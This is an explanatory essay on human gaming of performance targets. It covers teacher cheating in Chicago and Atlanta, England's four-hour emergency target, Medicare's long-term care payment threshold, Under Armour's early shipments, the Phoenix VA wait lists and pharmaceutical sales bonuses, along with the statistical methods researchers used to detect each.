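Staff who alter pupils' answers are clearly cheating, but this is hard to detect. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) developed a method for detecting it and applied it to Chicago's public schools. They had every answer given by every pupil in third to seventh grade on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills from 1993 to 2000. The data covered more than 40,000 classes, counting each year separately.

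They looked for two traces of cheating. The first is a large gain in scores that vanishes the following year, because the pupils never learned the material. Let g₁ be a class's rank for its average gain this year, from 0 for the lowest in the city to 1 for the highest, and let g₂ be the rank of the same pupils' gain next year. The measure is

SCORE = g₁² + (1 − g₂)²

A class that ranks at 0.98 one year and 0.05 the next scores 1.86, close to the maximum of 2. If the class ranked at 0.98 because it had an excellent teacher, its pupils should make roughly normal progress the year after. A rank of 0.50 in that second year would give the class a score of only 1.21.

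The second trace is an unusual pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of questions on many sheets, which leaves a block of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block least likely to have arisen by chance, given the pupils' backgrounds and their past and future scores. Ten bright pupils might well all get the first five questions right, since the easy questions usually come first, but it is suspicious if fifteen pupils in a weak class all get the last five right. They also measured how similar the pupils' answers were overall, whether the similarity was concentrated in certain questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions while answering hard ones correctly.

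Neither trace proves cheating by itself, since scores vary by chance and a class may share answers because it studied a topic together. The two traces are almost unrelated in most classes, but the chance of a vanishing gain rises steeply among those with the most suspicious answers. If 6% of ordinary classes had a vanishing gain and 20% of the most suspicious ones did, the estimate would be that 14% of the most suspicious classes cheated. With this approach, Jacob and Levitt didn't have to decide whether any particular class had cheated.

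They concluded that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of classes each year. The estimate ranged from 3.4% to 5.6%, depending on where they drew the line for an extreme value. When they shuffled pupils at random into imaginary classes, the method found no cheating. When they simulated teaching so effective that half the class got six more questions right, it flagged the class as cheating only 2% of the time.

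However, the method missed a lot of cheating. When Jacob and Levitt simulated a teacher who corrected three answers in a row for a quarter of the class, the method caught only 4% of cases. They also left out a practice that seemed common, in which almost every pupil's sheet ended with a long string of the same letter. The test had no penalty for guessing, so someone had probably filled in the blanks, but a teacher could say the class had learned to do this as a test-taking strategy.

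The strongest evidence comes from 2002, when the city let Jacob and Levitt choose classes to retest a few weeks after the first test, under conditions that ruled out cheating. They retested 117 classes, including 76 they suspected of cheating, according to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*. The table shows gains since the previous spring, in points on the test's standard scale. The average gain across the city was 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in math.

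| Classes | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Math, first test | Math, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

Classes with large gains and normal answers kept nearly all of their improvement on the retest. Lower effort by pupils would have reduced these classes' scores too, and so would the tendency of any class picked for unusually high scores to do worse the next time. Randomly chosen classes also fell by only 2.3 points.

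The middle row shows the harm most clearly. Pupils in these classes appeared to have made a normal year's progress on the first test, but the retest showed they had gained only about half as much as a typical Chicago class. The altered sheets would have hidden this shortfall from parents and the next year's teachers.

Jacob and Levitt couldn't tell from the records whether teachers or administrators altered the answer sheets, so they use "teacher cheating" to cover both. Third-grade teachers, who could give the test to their own pupils, were about 50% more likely to have a suspect class than teachers in other grades, who swapped classes for the exam. This suggests that some teachers acted alone. But a class was more likely to be suspect if other classes in its school were. Each school also had a coordinator who looked after the tests and delivered the answer sheets to the central office,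 so a principal or coordinator may have been responsible in some schools. By contrast, districts decided on the changes to menus and calendars in Virginia and Wisconsin.

Teachers' motives for cheating are also uncertain. In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national average in reading, and to make pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade repeat the year if their scores were too low. Each policy increased cheating in weak classes, by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points per test from a base of 1.1%, but did not significantly increase it in strong classes. Probation threatened the staff, but the promotion rule had no direct effect on teachers' pay, so some teachers may have changed answers to spare a child from repeating a year.

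Kindness is probably not the whole explanation. In suspect classes, staff were less likely to alter the answer sheets of pupils whose scores did not count in the official results. They cheated most often for pupils somewhat below the national average, who could pass the threshold used for probation with a few more correct answers.

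## Time limits in hospitals and patent offices

Some deadlines apply to each case separately. When a patient arrives at an English emergency department, staff have four hours to admit them to a ward, discharge them or transfer them to another hospital. A two-minute delay turns a departure at 3 hours 59 minutes from a success into a failure. The hospital can't move a case into another quarter, as a salesperson might move a sale, but it can treat the patient faster, end the visit too early or record the wrong time. Any of these would produce more departures just before the four-hour mark.

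The government announced the four-hour target in 2000. Hospitals had to meet it for 98% of patients from December 2004 and for 95% from November 2010, according to *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019). Managers who kept missing it were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011–12, a hospital that fell short of 95% in any week also paid a fine of about $300 for every patient who had stayed more than four hours, when the average payment for a visit was $140. A department with 1,000 patients a week would pay nothing if 50 of them stayed too long, but about $15,300 if 51 did. Even so, interviews with managers, doctors and regulators suggest that hospitals tried to get as many patients as possible out within four hours every day, even when they were already sure to meet the target.

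### A measurement week announced in advance

In the target's early days, hospitals also knew in advance when they would be measured. The interim goal for March 2003 was 90% of patients within four hours. *Hospitals take short term measures to meet targets* (Mayor, 2003) reports that the government warned hospitals it would measure their waiting times in the week starting March 24. The British Medical Association then surveyed senior emergency doctors, and HSJ (2003), a magazine for health managers, gives the results for 95 of England's 207 departments. In the week before the measurement, 55% of them met the target. This rose to 85% during the measured week and fell to 65% a week later.

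Of these departments, 72% made exceptional arrangements for the week. Nearly 60% used more agency staff, 23% had staff work double or extended shifts, and 16% cancelled planned operations. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, count the extra staff and the cancelled operations as gaming. Both fit the definition of manipulating test conditions, because hospitals changed the setting where the government measured them and then mostly changed it back. Patients who came that week probably did leave sooner, but some people waiting for surgery were worse off.

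The survey relied on doctors who chose to answer and who had reason to complain about the target. *Effectiveness of measures to reduce emergency department waiting times*, by Munro, Mason and Nicholl, measures the results better because it links answers from 111 departments to the government's waiting-time data. About a third of the departments had changed nothing. Among the others, the number of measures a department took mattered more than which ones it chose. This suggests that much of the improvement came from extra work and resources, which hospitals could not or did not keep up.

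Bevan and Hood also report gaming that helped patients less. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which stopped the ambulances from answering other calls. Hospitals also had 12 hours to find a bed for an emergency admission, and some met this target by putting trolleys in hallways and classifying them as beds. Ambulance services had eight minutes to reach life-threatening emergencies, and a third of the services had "corrected" slower response times to under eight minutes.

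However, waiting times improved between 2002 and 2004. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% to 5.3%, even though more people were using them. Patients' reports improved less. In surveys, 69% said they had left within four hours in 2002–03 and 77% in 2004–05, when the official figure was 96%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but a gap of 19 percentage points is a good reason to question the official figure.

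### How to estimate bunching

Measuring how many departures the target moved requires an estimate of how long patients would have stayed without it. Kuhn and Yu could compare the last day of the month with other days in the menswear stores they studied, but England's four-hour limit applied every day. Gruber and colleagues also lacked systematic records from before the target, so they used waiting times far from the limit to estimate how long patients would have stayed without it.

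They used records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments from April 2011 to March 2013, and counted departures in ten-minute intervals. Let c be the number of departures in an interval that ends w minutes after arrival. They fitted

c = β₀ + β₁w + β₂w² + … + β₁₀w¹⁰ + D(w) + u

where u is random variation and D(w) is a separate adjustment for each interval between 180 and 400 minutes. These adjustments absorb whatever is unusual near the limit, so the shape of the curve depends only on shorter and longer visits. Leaving out D(w) then gives a smooth estimate of how many patients would have left in each interval without the target.

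The table shows the idea with invented numbers and wider intervals.

| Minutes after arrival | Smooth curve | Actual departures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181–210 | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| 211–240 | 80 | 160 | +80 |
| 241–270 | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| 271–300 | 45 | 20 | −25 |
| 301–330 | 35 | 20 | −15 |
| 331–360 | 25 | 15 | −10 |

The excess before the limit, called the excess mass, and the shortfall after it, called the missing mass, are both 90 patients. The two should be equal if the target affected when patients left but not how many came, and Gruber and colleagues used this condition to decide where the affected range ends. They set the start of the range at 180 minutes by eye, because the distribution changes sharply there, and then adjusted the end until the excess equaled the shortfall, at 400 minutes.

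The main weakness of this method is that the curve has to be right in the range where nobody can observe it. It would be wrong if, for example, doctors rushed patients who would have left after two and a half hours, or made them wait while treating someone close to the limit. Gruber and colleagues looked for the second effect and found that when many patients were approaching four hours, new arrivals who would normally stay for three to four hours waited longer, so doctors did shift attention to the patients about to miss the target. They found no such effect for new arrivals with shorter expected visits. Their results also changed little when they started the affected range anywhere from 160 to 200 minutes.

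Even a perfect estimate of the excess mass gives only the number of cases. To find out whether the target helped or harmed the 90 patients in the invented example, a researcher has to look at what happened to them afterward.

### Shorter waits and fewer deaths

Gruber and colleagues estimate that the target shortened visits by 21 minutes, or 8%, among patients in the affected range. Patients who left before the limit only because of the target left 59 minutes earlier on average.

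Most of this was probably a real change. If staff had often rewritten departure times, some final digits would have been too common in the records. A test for this pattern suggested that they had falsified fewer than 1% of the times. Also, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12. They could have avoided the fines by changing a few more records if they had been willing to falsify them freely.

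Comparing death rates is harder, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. When a target moves some of them to an earlier departure, the death rate among early departures will rise even if nobody receives worse care. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate to expect from the change in the mix of patients alone:

expected rate = ρ × (rate for patients who would have left before the limit anyway) + (1 − ρ) × (rate for patients the target moved)

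where ρ is the first group's share of the patients who left between 180 and 240 minutes. In the invented table, 180 of the 270 patients in that range would have left by then anyway, so ρ is two-thirds. If 2% of them and 5% of the other 90 would normally die within a month, the expected rate is 3%. An actual rate of 2.6% would then mean that the target had reduced deaths by 0.4 percentage points.

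The target also reduced deaths within 30 days by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. After a year the reduction was 3%. The percentage shrinks mainly because many more patients have died by then, while the number of deaths avoided falls only slightly. Most of the patients saved in the first month therefore seem to have lived at least a year.

The target also distorted medical decisions. Hospitals admitted 4.6 percentage points more of these patients to wards, an increase of 12%, and ordered slightly more tests. The patients didn't have more procedures or spend more time on wards, so hospitals probably made many of the extra admissions just to meet the target. The extra admissions still raised the government's costs over 30 days by about 5%. If each death avoided gave the patient only one more year of life, that year cost about $43,000, slightly above the range the British health service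 normally accepts and well below the usual American benchmark of $100,000.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the patients whom doctors moved were as sick as others who would have waited equally long. If doctors picked the easier cases, the 5% in the example would be too high for those patients, and the target would seem to save lives when doctors had only selected healthier people. Gruber and colleagues tested this assumption with characteristics that a target can't change. The patients' ages and the share who came by ambulance matched what random selection would produce, and their past health was slightly worse than that. Doctors also had little opportunity to choose, since a typical department had only three or four patients approaching the limit at any time.

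These tests are reassuring but not conclusive. The characteristics they used explain only 6% of the variation in who died. A low figure is unsurprising for a rare event, but doctors at the bedside could have seen a lot that was missing from the researchers' data.

Gruber and colleagues also tried to find out why deaths fell. Across 36 diagnosis groups, deaths fell most where waits fell most. Extra admissions did not follow this pattern. When wards were crowded, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, but deaths fell by about as much. Faster care is therefore a better explanation than extra admissions, although they caution in a VoxEU summary that these comparisons are not causal. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a separate study of five million admissions, which found higher death rates among patients who waited more than five hours.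 Crowded departments and complicated illnesses could explain part of that difference.

On balance, the target probably saved lives. The spike just before four hours came with both pointless admissions and better results for patients. The estimate covers only the effect of the limit itself in departments that had already reorganized around it. It doesn't include the value of the staff and computer systems that hospitals added because of the target, or the harm from operations they cancelled in 2003.

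### The day on which the payment jumps

American long-term care hospitals had the opposite incentive, because they gained by keeping patients past a time limit. These hospitals treat seriously ill people who need prolonged care, often after a stay in an ordinary hospital. Their main source of income is Medicare, the public insurance program for older and disabled Americans. To avoid paying for a full stay when a patient left after a few days, Medicare paid a daily amount for stays up to a threshold and a lump sum for longer ones. It set the threshold for each diagnosis at five-sixths of the typical stay in the previous year.

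People in the industry called the threshold the "magic day". *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2018) calculates that hospitals received about $1,380 a day before the threshold, about $13,600 more on reaching it, and nothing for later days. The jump was worth about ten days of ordinary payments. It was larger for patients who had needed a ventilator for a long time. *Strategic Patient Discharge* (Eliason, Grieco and colleagues, 2017) reports that the average payment for these patients rose from $47,538 on the day before the threshold to $78,530 once they reached it.

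Hospitals discharged 6.8% of patients in the three days before the threshold and 25.7% in the three days after it. The threshold depended on typical stays, but Eliason and colleagues give several reasons to reject the explanation that this spike occurred because patients tend to recover at about that time. For ventilator patients, the threshold moved from day 30 in 2004 to day 27 in 2013, and the spike moved with it. In 2002, when Medicare still paid these hospitals according to their costs, there was no spike on those days. Hospitals sent 6.1 times as many ventilator patients home on the threshold day as on the day before, but the same number died on each day.

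The size of the spike also depended on who ran the hospital. For-profit hospitals discharged 9.2 times as many ventilator patients on the threshold day as on the day before, and nonprofit ones 4.6 times as many. When one of the two largest chains bought a hospital, the ratio rose from 8.7 to 15.1. The new owners are unlikely to have changed how fast patients recover. In a 2007 case, a Medicare inspector found that a Kansas hospital had kept a patient against the wishes of the family and the doctor, after calculating that it would lose $3,853.52 by discharging the patient.

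The spike understates the payment rule's effect on discharges. Suppose a patient has a 2% chance each day of dying or having to leave. Ten days before the threshold, the patient still has an 82% chance of reaching it, so the hospital has nearly as much reason to keep them as it would one day before. Einav and colleagues found no sudden drop in discharges just before the threshold when they combined all diagnoses. Fitting a curve to earlier days, as in the English study, would be misleading here because the payment rule had already affected discharges on those days.

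Both teams instead modeled the hospital's daily choice between discharging a patient and waiting, allowing for costs, payments and concerns other than money. Eliason and colleagues concluded that the average hospital kept patients about a week longer than it would have if payment had not depended on length of stay. The table gives both teams' simulations of other payment rules. Eliason and colleagues' simulations cover only the nine most common diagnoses, which account for 44% of spending on these hospitals.

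| Payment rule | Study | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| No financial incentive at the threshold | Eliason and colleagues | stays about a week shorter, saving over $500m a year |
| Higher daily payments and no jump | Eliason and colleagues | stays about a day shorter, saving about $46m a year |
| Reported costs plus 5% | Eliason and colleagues | no spike, but longer stays than under the existing rule |
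| Smaller lump sum, so that there is no jump | Einav and colleagues | saves about $13,000, or 25%, per admission |
| Best rule found that leaves hospitals no worse off | Einav and colleagues | saves about $2,100, or 4.5%, per admission |

Paying hospitals their costs plus 5% would remove all the bunching but make the waste worse, because they would profit from every extra day. So a smooth distribution doesn't prove that a payment rule works well. The largest savings are also less certain than they look, because the models don't account for the possibility that some hospitals might close or cut services if they lost that much income.

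The effect on patients' health is less clear than the effect on spending. Eliason and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that the practice led to worse outcomes for patients, but the abstract published in 2018 does not include this claim. Einav and colleagues followed all patients, including those who had left the hospital, so that the discharge of healthier patients could not distort the result. They found no change in death rates around the threshold. They also studied small changes in the threshold from year to year. When it moved by a day, the average stay changed by about 0.3 days. From this they estimated that an extra day in the hospital raised deaths within 90 days by at most 1.8%, or lowered them by at most 4.3%.

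Because 30% of patients died within 90 days of admission, a large effect on the death rate would have been hard to miss. The patients whose discharge dates shifted were relatively healthy, and most went home or to a nursing facility that could give them similar care. But the death rate does not measure infections, distress or weeks of unnecessary confinement, and an average could hide harm to some groups of patients. There is good evidence that Medicare paid for many days that did little to keep patients alive, but much weaker evidence on whether those days hurt anyone.

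Medicare changed the rule for fiscal 2018 and now pays for short stays at a graduated daily rate. SDAHO's *FY 2018 LTCH PPS Medicare fee-for-service final rule released*, a hospital association notice, describes the change as removing any financial incentive to delay discharge.

### Deaths after surgery and decisions on patents

A surgeon's published death rate can also count only deaths within 30 days of an operation. A team could then improve the rate by keeping a dying patient on life support until day 31. If teams did this, deaths would be unusually rare just before the limit and unusually common just after it. But doctors and families might produce the same pattern by agreeing to try treatment for a month and then stop, so it would need to be compared with deaths at hospitals that don't publish their rates. The missing spike in deaths at long-term care hospitals doesn't show whether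 surgical teams delay deaths, because those hospitals had no score that depended on when a patient died.

Surgeons can also protect their scores before an operation by refusing the patients most likely to die. Bevan and Hood cite anecdotal evidence that surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, including some who stood to gain most. When only about 2% of patients die, one more death makes a large difference to a surgeon's annual results. Refusing patients would not show up in the timing of deaths, so a study of bunching at day 30 would not detect it.

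Patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and the quality of their work is hard to judge. Suppose an examiner has to finish ten applications by Friday and completes six of them on Thursday night. A researcher can't tell from the dates alone whether the examiner read them carefully during the week and filed the decisions together, or hurried through all six at the end. Hurried work might lead to a patent that a court later cancels, or to a poorly argued rejection that the examiner has to rewrite. The first mistake raises the grant rate and the second lowers it, so the grant rate alone would be a poor measure of quality. A better test would compare similar applications that the same examiner handled early and late in the period, and check how many needed another round of review and whether other countries' patent offices reached the same decision.

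## What managers, staff and investigators have reported

Salespeople, caseworkers, teachers and others who work to deadlines usually know why they acted as they did, and whether someone told them to. For example, a patent examiner who files six decisions on a Thursday night knows whether she read the applications carefully, even if nobody can tell from the dates. Researchers have asked some of these people directly, and official investigators have questioned others and read their emails.

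### Executives and earnings targets

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 American financial executives and interviewed another 20. In a January 2005 draft, they report that most of the executives would avoid starting a project worth more than it cost if it meant missing the earnings analysts expected that quarter. Suppose a company is on course to earn exactly the $50m analysts expect, and a new project would cost $2m now and bring in $5m next year. If the company postpones the project, it meets the forecast but loses some of the gain, or all of it if the opportunity passes.

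The survey's best-known figure is 78%, but its meaning changed between versions of the paper. In the 2004 working paper, Graham and colleagues wrote that 78% of the executives "would give up" economic value for smooth earnings. In the published abstract, 78% admit to sacrificing it. It is safer to treat the figure as a measure of willingness, since executives can be willing to make a sacrifice they have never had to make.

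The executives also said they preferred real changes, such as postponing a project, to accounting choices that the rules allowed. This surprised the researchers, according to Duke's Fuqua School of Business in *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*. If the executives were frank, studies of accruals, such as Healy's, miss much of what companies do to reach a target, and they miss the costly kind of gaming. But the survey took place in late 2003, soon after several large frauds, when executives may have found it easier to admit to delaying a project than to adjusting the books.

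In a later article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, the same researchers concluded that companies trying to meet earnings targets had destroyed more value than the then-recent frauds. Supporting that claim requires an estimate of how much value each company gave up, which a survey of willingness to give it up can't provide.

Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2013) surveyed 169 chief financial officers of public companies for *Earnings Quality*. The survey was a follow-up on a related subject, not a replication of the earlier result. In a 2012 draft, Dichev and colleagues estimated from the officers' opinions that about 20% of firms manage their earnings.

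### Calls to former trainees

By the early 1990s, the Department of Labor was measuring whether trainees had jobs three months after leaving a job-training program, instead of on the day they left. In January and February 1994, Courty and Marschke telephoned administrators at the 16 training centers that had taken part in the National JTPA Study. Three declined, and two others did not answer the question about former trainees. Nine of the remaining 11 said that their staff had begun monitoring trainees up to the new follow-up date.

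One center called former trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13 to check that they were "ready for follow-up survey". Another called in week 10 and urged anyone without a job to find one by week 13. Staff also pressed employers to keep people on until then, and some centers offered childcare, transportation or clothing allowances. All the administrators said they did not contact trainees again after the third month.

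Some of this help may have been useful. A parent who can't arrange childcare may lose a good job in the first month, and one who gets through three months may keep it for years. But people still need help in week 14, so the cutoff suggests that staff were thinking about the measurement date. Federal rules may also explain part of the cutoff, because they limited what centers could offer people who had left, and states interpreted those limits differently.

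Most of the administrators answered from memory. Courty and Marschke also asked whether centers could influence an employer to keep a client, which is a slightly different question from whether they stayed in touch. So the two administrators who said they had no such influence may also have monitored former trainees.

### Under Armour's early shipments

From 2010 to 2016, the sportswear company Under Armour reported 26 consecutive quarters of year-on-year revenue growth above 20%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found that the company had supported the last part of this streak by shipping orders early. The SEC's *In the Matter of Under Armour, Inc* (2021) covers six quarters in which the company pulled forward about $408m of orders, typically by asking customers to accept goods in the current quarter that they had ordered for the next one.

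The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars. The third column is the amount the company had already moved into the previous quarter.

| Quarter | Pulled forward into it | Already moved out of it | Revenue compared with analysts' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2015 | 45 | not given | 29 above |
| October to December 2015 | 99 | 45 | 53 above |
| January to March 2016 | 17.5 | 99 | 12 above |
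| April to June 2016 | 10 | 17.5 | met |
| July to September 2016 | 65 | 10 | 18 above |
| October to December 2016 | 172 | 65 | missed |

The company would have missed the estimates in every quarter without that quarter's pull-forwards. By early 2016, however, its earlier pull-forwards were causing part of the shortfall. It needed $17.5m of early orders to reach the estimate for the first quarter, after moving $99m out of that quarter. Early shipments also made the next year's growth target harder to reach. An order moved from January 2016 to December 2015 lowers revenue for 2016 and raises the 2015 revenue against which growth is measured. Managers called this a "double impact on the growth rate" in internal emails.

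Senior managers told the finance group and sales staff to find orders that could ship early, and by July 2016 they were warning that growth below 20% "would be an extremely difficult story". One executive wrote that a private company would not make a planned December shipment, worth more than $50m, because the customer didn't want the goods until February.

Some of the early orders also cost Under Armour money. In September 2016, the company went back to a customer it had already asked to take more than $30m of goods early. The customer demanded 30% off, and Under Armour agreed to a 25% discount and an extra 30 days to pay in order to sell another $6.7m of goods. Software salespeople gave similar discounts to earn their commissions, but here the reward was a higher share price and the threshold was a forecast made by people outside the company.

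The SEC faulted Under Armour for what it told investors, not for shipping early. The company had attributed its growth to new products and a strong brand without mentioning that it was shipping orders early and taking sales from future quarters. The SEC did not find that the company had broken accounting rules when it recorded the revenue. The antifraud provisions it applied require only negligence, so it did not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive investors.

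Under Armour paid $9m without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested them. The SEC did not explain in its order how it learned of the practice. Still, the evidence that managers knew what they were doing is strong, because it comes from messages and meeting notes they wrote at the time.

### Who changed the answers in Atlanta

Jacob and Levitt could not tell from Chicago's test records whether teachers or administrators had altered the answer sheets, but investigators in Atlanta could question people directly. *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* had revealed improbable gains in scores there, as Downey (2015) recounts in *State*. The head of Georgia's student achievement office also told the governor that erasure rates on the 2009 state tests were highly suspicious, according to the Georgia Press Association (2012). The governor appointed three special investigators, who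 conducted more than 2,100 interviews with help from state agents.

In *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, completed in 2011, Wilson, Bowers and Hyde found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. Staff erased wrong answers and filled in the right ones, sometimes at weekend gatherings and with transparent answer keys to speed up the work. Others pointed to the correct answer during the test or read it aloud. Some children lost special educational help because their false scores were too high.

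The principal of Parks Middle School organized the cheating there. A teacher said the principal recruited him in 2006. He cut open the plastic around the test booklets with a razor blade, copied them, and resealed the plastic with a lighter. During test week, he and a growing group of colleagues changed answers in the testing coordinator's office. The coordinator would not allow cheating, so the principal once took him out for a "retirement lunch" while they worked. The teacher photographed the office beforehand so that he could put everything back. In the principal's first year, the share of eighth graders who met the math standard rose from 24% to 86%.

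It is harder to establish what the district's leaders knew. Wilson and colleagues concluded that the superintendent, Beverly Hall, and her senior staff "knew, or should have known" about the cheating, which combines two different accusations. The strongest evidence that they knew concerns Parks. An earlier inquiry had found cheating on a 2006 writing test there, and the investigators concluded that Hall knew of its findings. The district took no action against the principal, and Hall publicly praised his work.

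The number of people who cheated is also uncertain. Wilson and colleagues identified 178 educators as involved, of whom 82 confessed. Governor Nathan Deal's *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011) reports that all 178 "cheated", but it also describes the 38 principals among them as people who took part or should have known. At eight schools, the only person on the investigators' list was a principal who had not confessed. But Wilson and colleagues believed that many more people had cheated than they could name.

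The governor had said that teachers who told the truth should not face criminal prosecution. This made it safer to confess, but it may also have encouraged teachers to blame their superiors. Other evidence supports the confessions, though. The share of classes at Parks with suspicious erasures fell from 89.5% in 2009 to 4% in 2010, after the press took an interest and the state sent observers to some of the district's schools.

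In 2015 a jury convicted 11 of 12 defendants on charges that included racketeering, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Atlanta Public Schools Cheating Scandal*. Hall died during the trial.

### Missing waiting time in Phoenix

Schedulers at the veterans' hospital in Phoenix could hide a long wait by changing one date. They were supposed to ask each patient for the first day the patient wanted to be seen and record it as the "desired date". The official wait for existing patients ran from that date to the appointment, and the goal was 14 days or less. If a veteran asked on March 1 to be seen at once and the first opening was on April 10, the recorded wait should have been 40 days. If the scheduler entered April 10 as the desired date, the recorded wait would be zero.

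For new patients, the recorded wait began only when a scheduler made an appointment or put them on the official electronic waiting list, so the time a request spent on paper in a drawer did not count.

The case began with reports to the hotline of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) inspector general, and Congress later asked for a wider inquiry. The main complainants were two doctors at the hospital, one of them retired. The inspector general's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) found about 1,400 veterans on the official waiting list and more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on it. Investigators asked 40 primary care schedulers and supervisors about desired dates, and 30 said they based them on available appointments. Of 55 staff asked about paper printouts, 28 had made or received them.

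The score could also reward the hospital for leaving appointments empty. In February 2014 the head of primary care noticed that many appointments 30 to 90 days away were unfilled, although more than 1,000 new patients were waiting. Filling them would have shortened the waiting list but lowered the share of new patients seen within 14 days. He had asked whether clerks were leaving them open on purpose, and staff said no. But a scheduler later testified that an analyst had told her to leave veterans on the list until she could find them an appointment within two weeks.

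In 2014 the inspector general concluded that senior leaders knew about the delays and the unofficial lists, and that executives knew staff were using improper scheduling practices. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Summary of Investigation* (2017), which covers a longer joint inquiry with the FBI, reports no evidence that managers had planned to keep a secret list, delay appointments or manipulate the figures. These findings are compatible, because a manager can know about a bad practice and fail to stop it without having ordered it.

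Thirteen schedulers said they had improperly changed desired dates on supervisors' instructions. They implicated six supervisors, one of whom had died. The other five denied it. Two of the five said they had thought that if a patient turned down several early appointments, the date the patient finally accepted was the desired one, which may have been an honest mistake. Supervisors had also told staff to review every appointment with a wait of more than 14 days and correct mistakes. Some schedulers may have understood this as an order to remove long waits.

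Emails from November 2012 are harder to explain as confusion. One department head told specialists to choose a new desired date whenever the hospital couldn't see a patient within two weeks of the original date. Another told his staff, "The metric has to be met". The first department head said in his interview that he had believed he was passing on the correct rule and would never have emailed the whole department if he had thought it was gaming.

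Bonuses seem to have been a weak motive for the managers. Measures of access to care made up roughly 10% of the hospital director's performance rating in 2012 and 8% in 2013, and managers could get credit for improving without reaching the target. The director did receive an $8,495 award after claiming large improvements in access, but the VA later rescinded it.

The most serious allegation was that 40 veterans had died while waiting for appointments. The VA Office of Inspector General found that 40 people had died while on the official waiting list, but that alone doesn't show that the wait caused their deaths. Its doctors reviewed 3,409 patients and identified 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. They could not conclusively say that late care had caused the deaths.

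Investigators also found an innocent explanation for one suspicious number. National records showed fewer than 300 veterans on the hospital's waiting list, when there were about 1,400, because a faulty entry had stopped the computer from sending 1,046 records. A technician thought sabotage unlikely, since it would have required extensive knowledge of the system.

### Why testimony gives no rate

Investigators go where someone has complained or a number looks wrong. The Atlanta team examined schools with suspicious erasures and found cheating in 79% of them, so that figure is a poor guide to how common cheating is in schools generally. The VA's inspector general opened investigations at 93 sites because of allegations about them. This evidence leaves out both successful gaming that nobody reports and managers who refuse to game.

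Surveys can include people who have not been caught, but those people can decline to answer or make their conduct sound better than it was. The finding that 78% of executives would give up value covers only those who responded. Courty and Marschke's 11 administrators came from centers that had agreed to take part in an experiment, and the country had more than 620 centers.

A lack of written orders is also weak evidence that nobody gave orders. Investigators in Phoenix searched about a million emails and other files without finding intentional misconduct, but one scheduler said he had received his instructions by telephone. At Parks Middle School, the principal or one of his assistants only had to tell the teachers that it was "time to go".

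## What happened when the rules of measurement changed

Rule changes provide better evidence of how much a rule affects people in general than emails and interviews, which can show only why a particular manager acted. If salespeople stop holding orders back when their employer changes the pay plan, the old plan was probably why they did it. Such changes also reveal the drawbacks of each remedy, since people who lose one way of raising their score often find another.

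### From a quarterly bonus to a commission

In October 2008, at the urging of Kishore and colleagues, the pharmaceutical company they were studying replaced its quarterly bonus with a commission. The researchers had monthly sales figures for 458 territories, from 18 months before the switch to 18 months after it.

Under the old plan, salespeople who reached their quarterly quota earned a bonus of about 2.5% of that quota. The new plan cut each quota to 70% of its old level and paid 8.33% on all sales above that. Someone who exactly reaches an old quota of 100 earns the same under both plans, since 8.33% of 30 is 2.5. Someone who sells 90 earns nothing under the old plan and about 1.7 under the new one, while someone who sells 120 earns 2.5 under the old plan and about 4.2 under the new one. The new plan has no sudden jump in pay, but commission still starts at a threshold, so salespeople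 can still gain by moving orders, which they could not do if every sale paid the same rate.

To look for moved orders, Kishore and colleagues grouped sales teams by the share of the quota they had reached two months into the quarter. The table gives their estimates, converted to percentages, of how far sales differed from normal in the last month of that quarter and the first month of the next. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

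| Share of quota reached after two months | Bonus: last month | Bonus: next month | Commission: last month | Commission: next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | −34% | +36% | +32% | (+5%) |
| 67% to 100% | +16% | (+3%) | +10% | (0%) |
| 33% to 67% | +5% | −11% | +5% | (0%) |
| under 33% | −27% | +18% | (−17%) | (+8%) |

The top row is the best evidence that teams gamed the timing of sales. Under the bonus, teams that had already met the quota sold much less in the last month and much more in the next, as they would if they were delaying orders. Under the commission, teams that had already met the quota sold more in the last month, with no dip afterward. The model had predicted that they would pull orders forward, but these figures look more like the result of extra effort.

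The other rows are less clear. A team with less than a third of its quota may be having a bad quarter, and its sales may recover in the next one without any gaming. Teams with a third to two-thirds of the quota seem to have pulled some orders forward under the bonus, but their later dip was larger than the rise before it, so moved orders can't fully explain the dip. The teams with the largest swings, in the top and bottom rows, were also unusual, with each row making up only about 6% of the quarters.

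Steenburgh had found that salespeople at the office-equipment company shifted few orders. Kishore and colleagues suggest this is because its customers negotiated large purchases over a long time, while pharmacies placed many small orders that a salesperson could easily shift by a week or two.

### Did sales rise by 24%?

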